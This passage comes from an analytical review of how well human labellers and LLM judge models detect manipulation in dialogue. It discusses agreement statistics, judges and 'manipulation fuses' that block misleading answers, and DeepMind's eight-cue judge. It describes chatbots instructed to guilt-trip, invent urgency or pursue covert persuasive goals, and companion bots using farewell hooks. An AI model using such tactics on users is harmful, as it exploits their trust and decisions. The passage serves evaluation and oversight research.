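*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) uses material closer to the savings and fund messages. Three language models wrote conversations between a chatbot and a user about purchases, personal decisions, referendums and controversial opinions. In some, the chatbot was to use one of seven tactics from Noggle's encyclopedia article, such as guilt-tripping or peer pressure. In others, it was to be persuasive, with no tactic specified, or simply helpful. Seven labellers, who had each scored 100% on a screening test, rated how far they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative and that it used each tactic.

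Labellers saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations written to contain it, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones. On 100 conversations with three labellers each, Krippendorff's alpha for manipulation in general was 0.61, almost the same as for the films. Agreement may be slightly lower on real conversations. The generating model wrote both speakers' lines and was told to illustrate a named tactic, so the cues are probably more obvious than in a real sales chat.

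Contro and colleagues also report 0.80 on another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the first section's table of 100 arguments, chance agreement was 68% and kappa was 0.5. Under AC1, chance agreement is 32%, so the same 84% agreement gives a score of 0.76. AC1 is reasonable when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, but the difference between that 0.80 and the film study's 0.596 doesn't show that chatbots are easier to judge. Rare labels can distort alpha as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two people looked for a tactic called negative fabrication and never found it, so their alpha was a perfect 1.00.

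People agreed less about individual tactics than about manipulation in general. Alpha was 0.59 for peer pressure, 0.40 for playing up fears, 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for "negging" (making someone feel bad about themselves and implying that saying yes would fix it).

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored manipulation from 1 to 5 in 17 conversations with language models. They gave the same score only 35% of the time, but alpha was 0.61 because it counts near misses as partial agreement. Although that figure is very approximate with so few conversations, it suggests that people can roughly agree on how manipulative a conversation is even if they use the scale differently.

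### A harder judgement: which argument is more persuasive

People agree much less when asked which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) recruited 288 people online and showed each of them ten pairs of model-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. They had to choose the more persuasive argument in each pair. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and alpha was 0.118.

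The task was hard because one model had written all the arguments, for the same side of the same question, and participants could not call a tie. Manipulation labellers had some very clear cases, which raised their average agreement. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. People may find different arguments persuasive without anyone being mistaken.

Bamberger and colleagues also tested a judge model on these pairs, and it chose the majority's favourite 72% of the time. They then left out one participant at a time and compared how closely the judge and that person matched everyone else's choices. The judge did at least as well 84% of the time, but an individual is easy to beat on this test because one person's choices are a poor guide to everyone else's. If every pair had split participants in the same proportion, 56% agreement between participants would mean a split of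 about 67 to 33, so even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a given individual only about two times in three.

| Study | Material | Labellers per item | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogue | 3 | Manipulative or not | Kappa 0.596 |
| Gao and colleagues | Web-video dialogue | 3 | Manipulative or not | Kappa 0.52 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Reality-show dialogue | 5 | Any of 12 labels | Kappa 0.429 |
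| Contro and colleagues | Chatbot dialogue | 3 | Degree of manipulation | Alpha 0.61 |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Pairs of arguments | About 58 | More persuasive of two | Alpha 0.118 |

### Why labellers disagree

The definitions are broad. Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' definition would cover most advertising, since advertisers use language to change people's perceptions for their own benefit. One of their eleven techniques, "persuasion or seduction", includes using logical reasoning to lower someone's defences. The students had to decide for themselves how much self-interested influence was too much, and Wang and colleagues report that some set a higher threshold than others. Contro and colleagues' definition of gaslighting is also broad. It covers making someone doubt their own judgement and rely more on the manipulator's advice, which also happens when an assistant corrects a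 user's mistake. Labellers found gaslighting in 56% of the conversations in which the chatbot was only supposed to be persuasive.

Tighter definitions can produce almost perfect agreement. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp said goodbye to companion chatbots 1,200 times and checked the replies for six tactics, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") or that the chatbot would suffer. Alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 for each of the six apps. But the two coders were co-authors who had drawn up the categories after reading the replies, and every reply came at the same point in a conversation. Contro and colleagues also gave their labellers a definition for every tactic, yet agreement was poor, so definitions must also fit the material closely and not overlap. For *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy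 Matter?* (2026), an expert checked 100 labels that a model had given to turns in conversations about charity donations and rejected 16, mostly in cases that fell between two similar strategies.

Training can therefore resolve much of this kind of disagreement, but it does so by teaching people to apply the researchers' definition. Two coders who both label "You're leaving already?" as "premature exit" agree that it fits the category, but someone else may still think the reply is just friendly.

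Labellers may also understand the definition but lack the context they need to apply it. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, in which Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell. From a ten-second clip, a viewer can tell only that she is proposing a deal, and needs the rest of the story to see that she is deliberately withholding what the thing is and why it matters. Bian and colleagues gave two graduate students this kind of background for 100 clips from films and social-deduction games, and asked them which of six ways of handling information the speaker was using, from full disclosure to fabrication. Kappa was 0.782, well above the 0.596 for the film dialogues and the 0.52 for the web videos, even though the students chose among six options instead of two.

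That is the best evidence that context helps, but it isn't conclusive, because the six categories were also more precise than "manipulative" and Bian and colleagues did not have anyone label the clips without the background. The evidence from the other studies is only suggestive. Some of Wang and colleagues' students recognised scenes from well-known films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, so people labelling the same text may have known different things about it. Labellers also can't learn from training whether a particular deadline is real.

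Labellers may agree even when they all lack the context needed to judge a message. For example, if a chatbot invents a plausible closing date, three labellers may all believe it and mark the message as harmless.

Some labelling is careless, but carelessness does not look like the main reason people disagree. Wang and colleagues' student labellers said that long sessions tired them and made them see manipulation in too many dialogues, and Khanna and colleagues advised their labellers to do no more than 20 dialogues a day. Screening, shorter sessions and repeated items can prevent or catch much of this. But Gao and colleagues' labellers had passed a test and still disagreed on a third of the dialogues. Their confidence ratings also suggest that many of these disagreements were not random slips, although careless people can be confident too. For each dialogue, the researchers calculated the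 majority's share of the labellers' total confidence. If all three labellers were equally confident, a two-to-one vote would score 0.67. A quarter of all dialogues, or about three quarters of the disputed ones, scored 0.64 or less, which means that the outvoted labeller was more confident than the average of the other two.

Labellers plausibly disagree in part because their values or cultures differ, but there is very little direct evidence for this. For example, people who disagree about what a daughter owes her parents will disagree about whether the father in Barnhill's New York story induces too much guilt, and more facts would not settle it. The labelling studies are too small to detect such differences. Wang and colleagues found no notable difference between women and men, but only three of their 17 labellers were men. Gao and colleagues' twelve labellers included people born in Malaysia,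 China and Australia, but twelve people are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of temperament.

A better study would recruit large groups from several countries and have the same people label the same items again some weeks later. Careless labellers would often change their answers, while people with a different view of guilt or family duty would mostly repeat theirs. Training could make people with different views agree, but only by getting them to set those views aside. That is fine for testing whether a text meets a published definition, but a bad idea for finding out what ordinary users would object to.

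### What disagreement does to a test of a judge

If some labels are wrong, a judge model that classifies those arguments correctly will be marked wrong. How much this lowers its score depends on how accurate the labellers are. Nobody can observe that accuracy directly, but the labellers' agreement with each other gives an estimate.

Suppose two people each answer yes or no for a set of texts, half of them manipulative. Suppose also that every text has a correct answer, that both people are right with the same probability $p$ on either kind of text, that this is better than guessing, and that one person's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 80% of the texts, then

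$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

Each labeller is right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore score about 89% against either labeller's labels, and all of its apparent errors would be the labeller's. A judge exactly as accurate as the labellers would score 80%, only nine points lower. Differences between other judges shrink too. Judges that are right 95% and 90% of the time would score about 85% and 81%.

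The film study's 82% agreement gives a ceiling of about 90% by the same formula, and the web-video study's 78% gives about 87%. Both figures are rough because about two thirds of the labels in each set were "manipulative", and people may not be equally accurate on manipulative and non-manipulative dialogue.

The shakiest assumption is that labellers make mistakes independently. Without it, agreement between labellers sets an upper limit on their accuracy but no useful lower limit. When two equally accurate people disagree on 20% of texts, each is wrong on half of those, so neither can be more than 90% accurate. If both also miss invented deadlines in another 15% of texts, each is only 75% accurate, though they still agree on 80%. A perfect judge would then score 75% against their labels, and a judge that missed only those deadlines would score higher.

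The assumption that every text has a correct answer may also be wrong. If the father's guilt trip is manipulative by one reasonable standard and not by another, there is no perfect judge to compare with, and a score of 89% would only mean that the judge usually agrees with one labeller. This matters particularly for Contro and colleagues' set, which has 719 reviews of 553 conversations, so most conversations have only one person's opinion to test against.

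### Majority labels, expert labels or the whole spread

The usual remedy is a majority vote. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three people who are each right 89% of the time is right about 96% of the time, so the ceiling for a perfect judge rises from 89% to 96%. Voting is cheap and works well against individual careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. If the disagreement comes from values, the vote only records which view was more common among the people hired. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In the film set, 1,085 of the 4,000 majority labels were decided two to one.

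Some researchers keep only the cases without serious dispute. Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both offer a version of their data with only the dialogues that annotators labelled unanimously. De Freitas and colleagues analysed only replies on which both coders agreed, and *CLAIM* (2025) describes an effort to include only courtroom dialogues with a majority consensus. This gives cleaner labels and makes sense for checking whether a judge can handle the obvious cases, but it removes the cases where a developer would most want to know how the judge behaves. Judges look somewhat better without the disputed cases, as GPT-4 Turbo did on the film dialogues. Researchers who report a score from such a set should also report how many disputed items they left out.

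Experts are the natural choice when the verdict depends on knowledge. A financial adviser could notice that the fund message leaves out fees and risk, which a student might miss. Experts can also learn a detailed rubric and apply it consistently, which a developer needs in order to count cues. But no profession is the obvious authority on manipulation. A psychologist may recognise a guilt trip but know nothing about funds, and two philosophers may have views about both and still disagree. If a small team wrote the rubric together, its members will agree partly for that reason. It is therefore useful to collect expert and lay labels for the same material, as Google DeepMind did in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

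The third option is to keep every individual label and test whether the judge reproduces the spread. If 60 people out of 100 call a message manipulative, a good judge would report something near 60% instead of a confident yes. This fits Cohen's view that manipulation is a matter of degree, and it avoids penalising a judge for being unsure where people are divided. However, collecting enough labels is expensive. Bamberger and colleagues had almost 58 opinions on each pair, enough to estimate a split, while three labellers can only produce three to nothing or two to one. A raw spread also doesn't separate mistakes by tired labellers from principled disagreement, and a developer deciding whether to release a model must still pick a cut-off.

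Keeping the individual labels is still the better default, because researchers can compute a majority from them later but can't recover them from the majority. Asking people for a short reason, and letting them say that they can't tell, would help show whether they disagreed about the definition, the facts or what is acceptable. Wang and colleagues' students could answer "cannot decide" when naming the technique or the victim's vulnerability, but could answer only yes or no to the main question of whether the dialogue was manipulative.

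## Judge models tested against human labels

The first models researchers tried as judges flagged manipulation far too often. To find film dialogues to label, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, to search a large archive of scripts for manipulative ones. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 of them manipulative, a precision of 34%.

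### Early tests on film dialogue

Wang and colleagues gave three models the 899 dialogues that all three student labellers had called non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of them (35%) as manipulative. Two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, flagged 895 and 879, so they barely distinguished between dialogues. The models often mistook rudeness for manipulation, and they could flag a dialogue because of swearing even when neither speaker was trying to control the other.

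On a test set of 583 dialogues with unanimous labels, about 69% of them manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo was right 65.7% of the time and Llama-2-13B 69.6%. A program that always answered "yes" would have done better than GPT-4 Turbo and about as well as Llama, which flagged nearly everything. GPT-4 Turbo's precision (0.788) and recall (0.682) imply a kappa of only about 0.26. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 72.4% and its kappa to about 0.36. Since the labels were unanimous, disagreement among the human labellers doesn't explain these errors.

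GPT-4 Turbo was worse still at naming the technique. It found 88% of the cases that the labellers had marked as playing the victim, but only about one in eighteen of the cases it flagged matched the labels. For "persuasion or seduction", 78% of the cases it flagged matched, but it found only 40% of those the labellers had marked.

### Better prompts and trained judges

Psychologists have found that people who are good at reading others' intentions are better at noticing subtle differences in them. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to GPT-4 by having it summarise what each speaker wanted, then giving it the dialogue again with both summaries and asking whether the dialogue was manipulative. On a larger sample of the undisputed film dialogues, this method was 72.6% accurate, compared with 67.7% for a plain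 question and 70.3% for asking the model to reason step by step.

The gain came from fewer misses, which fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Only about 270 of the dialogues were non-manipulative, so the improved judge wrongly flagged 41% of them. Ma and colleagues argue that misses matter more because early detection can protect a victim's mental health. That is reasonable if a counsellor reads every flag and most of the material is already suspicious. If only 1% of dialogues were manipulative, about 2% of this judge's flags would be right.

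The summaries of intent were also guesses based on the same words. Two annotators read 50 manipulative dialogues and found that the summaries were right about who the manipulator was in 82% of them. Before discussing the cases, the annotators had agreed on who the manipulator was only 74% of the time. They checked no harmless dialogues, so their review can't show whether the model was inventing bad intentions where there were none, which could explain the extra false alarms.

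Training on the labels helped more than prompting. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on other film dialogues from their collection, and it reached 76.8%. RoBERTa-base, a far smaller model that can only classify text, reached 76.6%. Training on existing collections of hate speech or posts about stress made little difference. The models trained on the labels most likely did better because they had learned what this group of students counted as manipulative. That is useful for reproducing the students' labels, but the students may have misjudged what counts as manipulation.

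Gao and colleagues used a large model to write extra training dialogues and explanations, then trained a smaller model on them. They report an accuracy 14.0% higher than the strongest alternative's. They found that the large model explained "manipulative" verdicts well but justified "not manipulative" verdicts poorly. Its explanations for harmless dialogues mostly listed cues it hadn't found, such as emotional appeals, ambiguous wording or gaslighting. To give the smaller model more to learn from, they also trained it to criticise faulty explanations. This may well improve scores, but a list of missing cues is still poor evidence that a message is honest.

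GPT-4 and Llama-2 are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. It is still worth comparing any new score with that of a program that always answers "yes".

### Manipulation fuses

In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) tested whether models could detect manipulation by other models. They proposed "manipulation fuses", judges that would block a misleading answer or attach a warning before the user saw it.

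Five models wrote 140 hints for quiz questions. The prompts for 120 of them told the model to mislead the player or argue for a wrong answer, and the other 20 told it to give a truthful hint. Three annotators decided that 72 of the 120 attempts had worked, meaning that the hint argued for a wrong answer without contradicting itself or revealing the deception. The same five models then judged each hint, once on its own and once with the prompt that had produced it.

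Every judge caught more misleading hints when it could see the prompt given to the writer. With the prompt, GPT-4 caught all 72 and Mixtral-8x7B caught 93%. But many of the prompts told the writer to generate a false hint, so a judge could tell from the prompt alone that the hint was misleading. Precision was lower, at 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for Mixtral, which means about a third of the hints they flagged were not misleading.

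GPT-4's precision implies about 37 false alarms alongside its 72 correct flags. Nearly all of them must have come from the 48 failed attempts, in which a model was told to mislead but failed to, because GPT-4 made only two mistakes on the 20 truthful hints across both rounds. In one failed attempt, Mixtral ignored a request to justify a wrong answer about the US army and correctly explained that soldiers are called GIs. A judge that bases its verdict on the model's instructions could flag even that reply.

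The wording of the judges' question probably caused some of the false alarms too. The judges had to say whether a hint contained "misleading or false information", while the annotators also required that the hint not reveal this. The judges could therefore flag a hint that described itself as false, even though it failed the annotators' test. Wilczyński and colleagues mention one that began "False Hint" and then steered the player away from the correct answer, "Addams". Nobody could tell that it was wrong without seeing the quiz question.

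The persuader's instructions are good evidence of its purpose, but a judge that sees them may label the persuader manipulative because of them and give little weight to what it wrote. A developer could check for this by including conversations in which a model ignored instructions to manipulate.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most substantial attempt to build and check a judge of manipulation, as part of a study testing Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in Britain, the United States and India first rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while a control group read arguments on cards. Everyone then gave an opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part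 of a bonus.

The model always argued for one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other condition, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. The judge rated only the model's replies in the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked the judge only on that subject. Nearly 2,400 people had such a conversation, so the judge must have rated at least about 12,000 replies.

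The judge checked each reply for eight cues, which the researchers had chosen with experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. A reply counted as manipulative if it contained at least one cue.

| Cue | What the definition covers | What the wording may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to come | How likely the reward is |
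| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to act by stressing limited time or supply | Whether the limit is real |
| Appeals to guilt | Making someone feel that they are doing wrong by acting or not acting | Whether the guilt is deserved |
| Appeals to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | How serious the danger is |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad traits, or blaming someone unfairly | Whether the blame is fair |
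| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in other people, the news or institutions | Whether the source deserves trust |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | Whether the person is mistaken |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group | Whether the norm exists |

The definitions treat the facts in the last column inconsistently. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, so the judge needs some idea of how serious the danger is. Despite its name, false urgency is defined only as pressure from a limited timeframe, so an honest deadline would fit. "Doubt in environment" would fit an assistant that correctly tells a user that a news story is wrong.

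One of the British policies was to let the police use live facial recognition in public. A card in the control group included a warning that the technology had led to documented cases of innocent people being jailed. The same warning from Gemini might well have alarmed a participant. Whether it would be an appeal to fear depends on whether Gemini exaggerated how often this happens, and a judge would need to know about the documented cases to decide.

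The judge found cues in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model's instructions were only to help the participant decide.

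That ordering is evidence in the judge's favour, and it doesn't depend on labels. A judge that responded to nothing relevant would have given similar figures for all three. But a judge that reacted only to heated language, as the early models did when they confused manipulation with rudeness, might have produced the same ordering. The 30.3% also isn't a measure of recall, because Gemini was instructed to use the cues but may not have used them in every reply. The other 69.7% could include both replies without cues and replies whose cues the judge missed.

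The judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in helpful conversations, so its false alarms there can't exceed 1.9% of replies. Doubt in one's environment made up a larger share of the flags in these conversations than in persuasive ones, possibly because a helpful assistant often has to tell people that something they have read is unreliable. The false alarm rate may be above 1.9% for persuasive replies, which give a judge many more chances to mistake a strong argument for a manipulative one.

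### How closely the judge matched people

To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from earlier versions of their experiments. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, and others from experts and their own team. The judge was a model whose prompt included a few labelled examples.

The first test used replies that the researchers had picked as clear examples of having or lacking each cue. Two to five outside experts, all university professors who study manipulation, deception or persuasion, labelled each one. The judge's accuracy was 0.948, its precision 0.928 and its recall 0.938. If these figures pool all the examples, about 39% contained the cue, the false-positive rate was below 5% and kappa was about 0.89. The judge could apply the definitions to textbook cases, which is an improvement on models that flagged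 a third or more of harmless dialogues. But the test didn't cover the cases on which people disagree.

The second test used a challenge set of up to 100 replies per cue, all replies in which an earlier version of the judge had found that cue. Two non-experts labelled each reply using written definitions and examples, and an updated judge labelled it again. Accuracy fell to 0.573 and precision to 0.699.

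If these two numbers pool all eight cues, they also set a minimum for how often the judge missed a cue. The judge agreed with people on 57.3% of the items, so correct flags made up at most 57.3% of them. It made about three wrong flags for every seven correct ones, so wrong flags made up at most 25% of the items. Since the judge disagreed with people on 42.7% of the items, at least 18% must have been cues that people saw and the judge didn't. The judge therefore caught at most 76% of the cues that people saw (its recall).

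Neither test measures the judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations. Those consist mostly of plain replies that nobody would flag, which the challenge set left out on purpose, so overall accuracy should be well above 0.573. But the flags may still often be wrong, because many of them will fall on borderline replies. If three in ten flags were wrong, as in the challenge set, the 8.8% would fall to about 6%, and counting the cues the judge missed would raise it again by an unknown amount. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure, because the judge would have to make far more errors in one condition than in the other to create a gap that large by mistake.

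### What an alpha of 0.15 can support

Finally, experts labelled a small number of replies from the challenge set. They agreed with the judge at an alpha of 0.15 and with the lay labellers at an alpha of −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has therefore captured "a more stable, albeit conservative, representation" of the cues than lay people have.

The 0.15 is too close to chance to give this reading much support. If half of the replies contained the cue, 0.15 would mean that the experts and the judge agreed on about 57 or 58 replies in 100, and −0.046 would mean that the experts and the lay labellers agreed on about 48, compared with 50 by chance. In a sample of 50 replies, the margin of error on each percentage would be about 14 points either way, more than the difference between them. Akbulut and colleagues don't give the number of replies, but a small sample can't establish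 that the judge agrees with experts more than lay people do.

The figures are even harder to interpret because the researchers chose only replies that an earlier judge had flagged. This probably lowered the experts' agreement with the updated judge. In the earlier example of 100 arguments, the judge and the human labeller had a kappa of 0.5, but most of their agreements were on arguments that neither had flagged. If the sample included only the 20 arguments that the judge flagged, the human would agree with the judge on 12 and kappa would be 0, even though the judge was the same. The effect would be weaker in the DeepMind study because the updated judge rejected some of the replies, but it works in the same direction. On unselected conversations, the judge's agreement with experts might be much higher than 0.15.

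The selection could also have made the judge look better than it is. A reply containing a cue that the earlier judge always missed could enter the challenge set only if that judge had mistakenly flagged the reply for some other reason. Suppose experts and lay people both notice a type of guilt trip that the judge always overlooks. Those replies would count as agreement between experts and lay people and as disagreement with the judge, but the challenge set would contain hardly any of them.

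An alpha between the judge and the experts doesn't test the separate claim of stability. To show stability, the researchers would have to ask the judge about the same replies several times with slightly different wording, or show that the experts agree with one another. If the experts' agreement with each other was also near zero, there would be no shared expert view for the judge's ratings to match. The team had also drawn up the eight cues in workshops with outside experts. If the experts in the comparison already knew the scheme, they and the judge may have shared an interpretation of the definitions that lay people had to work out from a page of instructions.

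Still, the result weakens the challenge set as evidence against the judge. The judge scored 0.573 against lay labels, but if those labels bear almost no relation to experts' judgements, a judge could be right and still score badly. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had no labels good enough to show whether the judge was right about borderline replies. They acknowledge that the cues are partly a matter of interpretation, and they plan to improve the definitions and the training of labellers.

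### Checking one rule at a time

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement on a related task. They wrote rules meant to stop chatbots from posing as human, encouraging emotional attachment or prolonging conversations for their own sake. For example, a chatbot may not claim to have hobbies or a body, or flatter the user unprompted. Manipulation is a broader concept, but the rule against hooks that keep people talking describes much the same behavior as the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied in companion chatbots.

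The benchmark has 969 opening messages. About a third are real messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and the rest are other real messages that models rewrote. For each message, the researchers listed the rules that a reply might break, which gave 3,147 checks for each of the 26 models they tested. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then checked each reply against one rule at a time. It never had to decide whether a reply was harmful or manipulative overall.

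Six annotators labelled 90 replies, with two annotators per reply, using the same yes-or-no question. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76, so the judge agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. In a second study, six annotators labelled 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge's kappa was 0.65, and the annotators' was 0.73.

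Huang and colleagues also compared those 180 labels with the verdicts of two other judges given the same rules. The table shows kappa for five of the rules and for all nine together.

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
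| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Deferring to the user's mistakes | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Each rule was tested on only 20 replies, so small differences aren't meaningful. The result for flattery is harder to dismiss, because all three judges did much worse than the people. A judge can tell from the words alone that a chatbot has claimed to enjoy hiking, and the claim is false whoever the user is. But to identify flattery, the judge has to decide whether the praise is more than the user's message deserves. The people mostly agreed about that, so the rule can't have been too vague for them to apply.

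The human labelers belonged to the researchers' own group, though, so they may have understood the rules in the same way as the people who wrote them. The researchers had also rewritten the rules repeatedly until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. That is a sensible way to build a judge, but some of the agreement comes from fitting the wording to one model. With the same wording, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.18 on conversation hooks, compared with 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who uses a published rubric with a different judge therefore can't assume that the published agreement figures still apply.

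### More valid, or only more consistent

How researchers choose test items can apparently affect agreement at least as much as how narrow the question is. The DeepMind judge also worked from written definitions and looked for specific cues, yet its agreement with experts was about 0.89 on clear examples and 0.15 on a few hard ones. Huang and colleagues took their replies from the main benchmark without looking for difficult cases, and their result of 0.71 falls between the two. The gap between 0.71 and 0.15 therefore doesn't show that narrow rubrics solve the problem.

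Studies of other behaviour have found similar results. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity norms, three people and two judge models labelled about 1,000 replies using the same decision rubric. The judges agreed with the human majority about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.857 and 0.868. Agreement was lowest, for the people as well as the judges, when the request for misconduct was covert, and covert cases matter most for manipulation.

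A detailed coding scheme does not guarantee agreement either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. Its judge model and two experts used the same codebook. One of the codebook's finer distinctions concerned what happened to the disputed claim. The judge's kappa with an expert on this distinction was 0.52, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. A better judge would have helped little, because the experts themselves found the distinction hard to apply.

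Narrow rubrics make verdicts more consistent by keeping each judge and labeller from applying a private definition of "manipulative". GPT-4 Turbo apparently counted swearing as manipulative, a mistake it would have had less room to make under a rule that asked only about false deadlines. Verdicts can still vary for other reasons. When Huang and colleagues reworded 18 of their opening messages without changing the meaning, the verdict on the chatbot's reply changed in 21.9% of 324 comparisons. Some of those changes may reflect real differences between the replies rather than inconsistent judging. Even so, anyone who tests a chatbot with a single wording could easily get a different result with another.

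Narrow rubrics make a verdict more valid when the judge can answer the question from the text alone, as with a chatbot that claims to have a body, or from facts the developer supplies. For example, a judge given the terms of an offer can check whether a message states a closing date that isn't in them, and a yes would be good evidence of trickery. Asking whether the message puts pressure on the user leaves much more to the judge's interpretation.

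A judge model that answers every narrow question correctly may still reach the wrong verdict on the whole message. None of the eight cues covers the 40% loss that the fund message leaves out, so a panel of professors could agree with the judge on every cue and still miss the message's most serious flaw.

A holistic question, such as whether the message manipulates the user, allows a judge to notice the omission, but it also lets the judge fall back on its own idea of manipulation. As a compromise, a developer could ask the narrow questions first, with the relevant documents attached, and then ask for an overall verdict, with "cannot tell" as one of the answers. That would show the developer which facts the verdict was based on, but the verdict would still need checking against human judgments.

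The best way to compare the two approaches would be to give one judge the same conversations under both kinds of question, then check its answers against labels from people who knew the terms of the offer, the fund's history and the assistant's instructions. The narrow questions would have made the judge more valid if they brought it closer to those labels, but merely more consistent if they only brought it closer to labellers who had the same rubric but not that background. None of the studies described here ran that comparison, yet researchers already rank models with judges of this kind. *CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies across 1,000 scenarios. It acknowledges as a limitation that assessing covert strategies "inherently involves subjective interpretation".

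## Whether judges agree with each other and with the effect on people

When human labels are too unreliable to show whether a judge is right, researchers can still test whether its verdicts agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether they predict what they should (predictive validity). A new depression questionnaire, for example, should give much the same results as existing ones, and people who score highly on it should be more likely to need treatment later. Measures of manipulation have mostly done badly on both tests, though these failures are weaker evidence against judge models than they first appear.

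### Nine evaluations of the same models

Dementaviciute and colleagues tested fifteen models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of nine published methods for measuring how persuasive a model is. In one method, the model tried to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it rewrote a text to make it more persuasive, and in a third it played a con artist asking for money. GPT-4.1 mini played the person being persuaded in seven of the methods, and GPT-4o was the judge in the three that needed one.

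The researchers then compared how the nine methods ranked the models. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Leaving out one method that gave unstable results, the average correlation was only 0.25. Across all nine, seven different models came first at least once, and Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another.

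Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers randomly split each method's test items in half, the two halves produced similar rankings of the models. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29.

| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All eight stable methods | 0.25 |
| Five rational persuasion methods with each other | 0.56 |
| Three manipulation methods with each other | 0.03 |
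| Manipulation methods with the other five | 0.06 |
| All eight, on the ten smaller models only | 0.35 |
| All eight, on the five most capable models only | 0.00 |

The three manipulation methods were the con artist game, a second game in which the model had to get its target to say a secret word without noticing, and a task in which it wrote a paragraph supporting a false claim. Their rankings had almost nothing in common. This pattern is only suggestive because there were so few methods, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods.

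Refusals explain part of the disagreement among the eight methods. The researchers gave a refused attempt a score of zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Fable 5.1 refused to play the secret-word game at all, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of the con artist game. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation among the methods from 0.25 to 0.34, and more than half of that rise came from leaving out Fable 5.1's refusals in the secret-word game.

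Models can also decline without saying so. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs and so got a low score. In the paragraphs where it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only such paragraphs for every model raised this method's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. A model may therefore score low on a manipulation test because it is unwilling to manipulate, even if it would be very good at it.

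Methods that measure honest persuasion agree partly because more capable models tend to be better at it, so the methods all tend to rank those models higher. Removing the part of each ranking that capability predicted lowered the average correlation between rankings from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Evaluations can disagree when judges don't

These figures compare whole evaluations, each with its own task, target and scoring rule, rather than judges. Six of the nine methods used no judge model, and the judge in the secret-word game only had to decide whether the target had noticed the word.

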